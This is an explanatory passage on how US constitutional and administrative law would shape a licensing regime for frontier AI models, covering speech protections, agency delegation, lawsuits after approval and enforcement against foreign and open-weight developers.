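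Even if releasing a model is speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval requirement as long as developers have enough procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and proof from the censor that a film was not protected. An AI regulator could have trouble meeting the last requirement, because approval normally makes the company prove its case. A law would be easier to defend in court if it regulated what a model can do, such as break into computers, rather than the opinions it expresses.

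A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. Courts would presume it unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### What Congress can delegate, and how courts check it

An agency would need a new law before it could require approval of frontier AI. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has demanded clear permission from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. Licensing frontier AI would almost certainly raise such a question, so an old law on exports or communications would be a weak basis for it.

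Congress can leave the details to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The Supreme Court kept this fairly lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It also let the FCC use a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund, because the FCC kept the final say. Private AI assessors would probably be lawful if a government agency kept the final say over their work.

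For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice, so if an AI law left a term like "frontier model" unclear, a judge would decide what it means. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the discretion to define a term or set a threshold, and a well-written AI law would do so.

Judges still give agencies considerable discretion over scientific evidence. When the FDA refused to approve flavoured e-cigarette liquids, the makers argued that it had changed its evidence requirements after they had applied. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of this argument in 2025. The ruling is encouraging for an AI regulator, which would also have to change its tests as it learned more.

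Fines may be harder to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. An AI regulator might also have to go to court to collect a fine of $1 million a day.

Mark and Scher consider slow procedure one of the largest obstacles. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer the important ones, which can take longer than a model stays on the market. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the basic duties into the law and allowing a faster procedure for updating tests. The law should also specify when a developer becomes entitled to an approval, since taking away an entitlement requires notice and a chance to object. That process can be slow, as it was when the FDA sought to withdraw its approval of Makena.

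### Lawsuits after approval

In American drug law, approval usually does not protect a company from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that a patient could sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review for medical devices, blocks most state lawsuits over a device's design and warnings. Patients can generally still sue over devices cleared through the 510(k) route, because the FDA has only compared those devices with older ones.

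Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes medical-device law as a model for AI in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). She argues that lawsuits bring out facts about harm that a regulator can use to improve its rules, and that those rules help courts decide what a careful company would have done. In earlier work on preemption, the rule that federal law can override state law, she argued that judges should consider whether the agency had examined the risk in dispute.

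If this applied to AI, a developer whose model passed a federal test of whether it helps with biological weapons might have some protection from a claim about that danger, but none from a claim that its chatbot encouraged a suicide if the regulator had never looked at that risk. This division is sensible because it rewards developers for submitting evidence without turning one approval into general immunity.

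The Vioxx case supports Sharkey's point about information. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found, from Merck documents disclosed in lawsuits, that the company's analyses had shown more deaths among Alzheimer's patients taking Vioxx than it made clear to the FDA at the time. Merck disputed this. Rogers also found that injuries fell for some types of device after the FDA loosened its rules, possibly because their makers had become easier to sue.

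Lawsuits work less well for AI because a victim may be unable to prove which company's model or instructions caused the harm, and because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay. A House Democrat's draft from October 2026 would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That could help with the problem of proof, but not with damages too large to pay. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, Stan reports. If those include laws that let victims sue, Congress would need to provide a federal replacement.

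### Developers in other countries

The FDA can inspect a foreign drug factory and, if the factory refuses, stop its products at the border. A foreign developer can supply an AI model without shipping anything, so a regulator has to act on something else within its reach, such as a local office, a bank account, a customer or an app store.

A foreign developer that wants to do business in a large market has good reason to comply with its rules. The EU requires most developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there, which gives officials someone to deal with. A country can also punish its hospitals and banks for using unapproved models.

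Enforcement is much weaker against a company with no presence in the regulator's jurisdiction. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total for violating privacy law. Clearview has no office in the EU and has largely ignored the fines.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. When Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the parameters of DeepSeek's models and run them. A government cannot make a foreign developer submit such a model for testing before publication unless the developer's own government cooperates.
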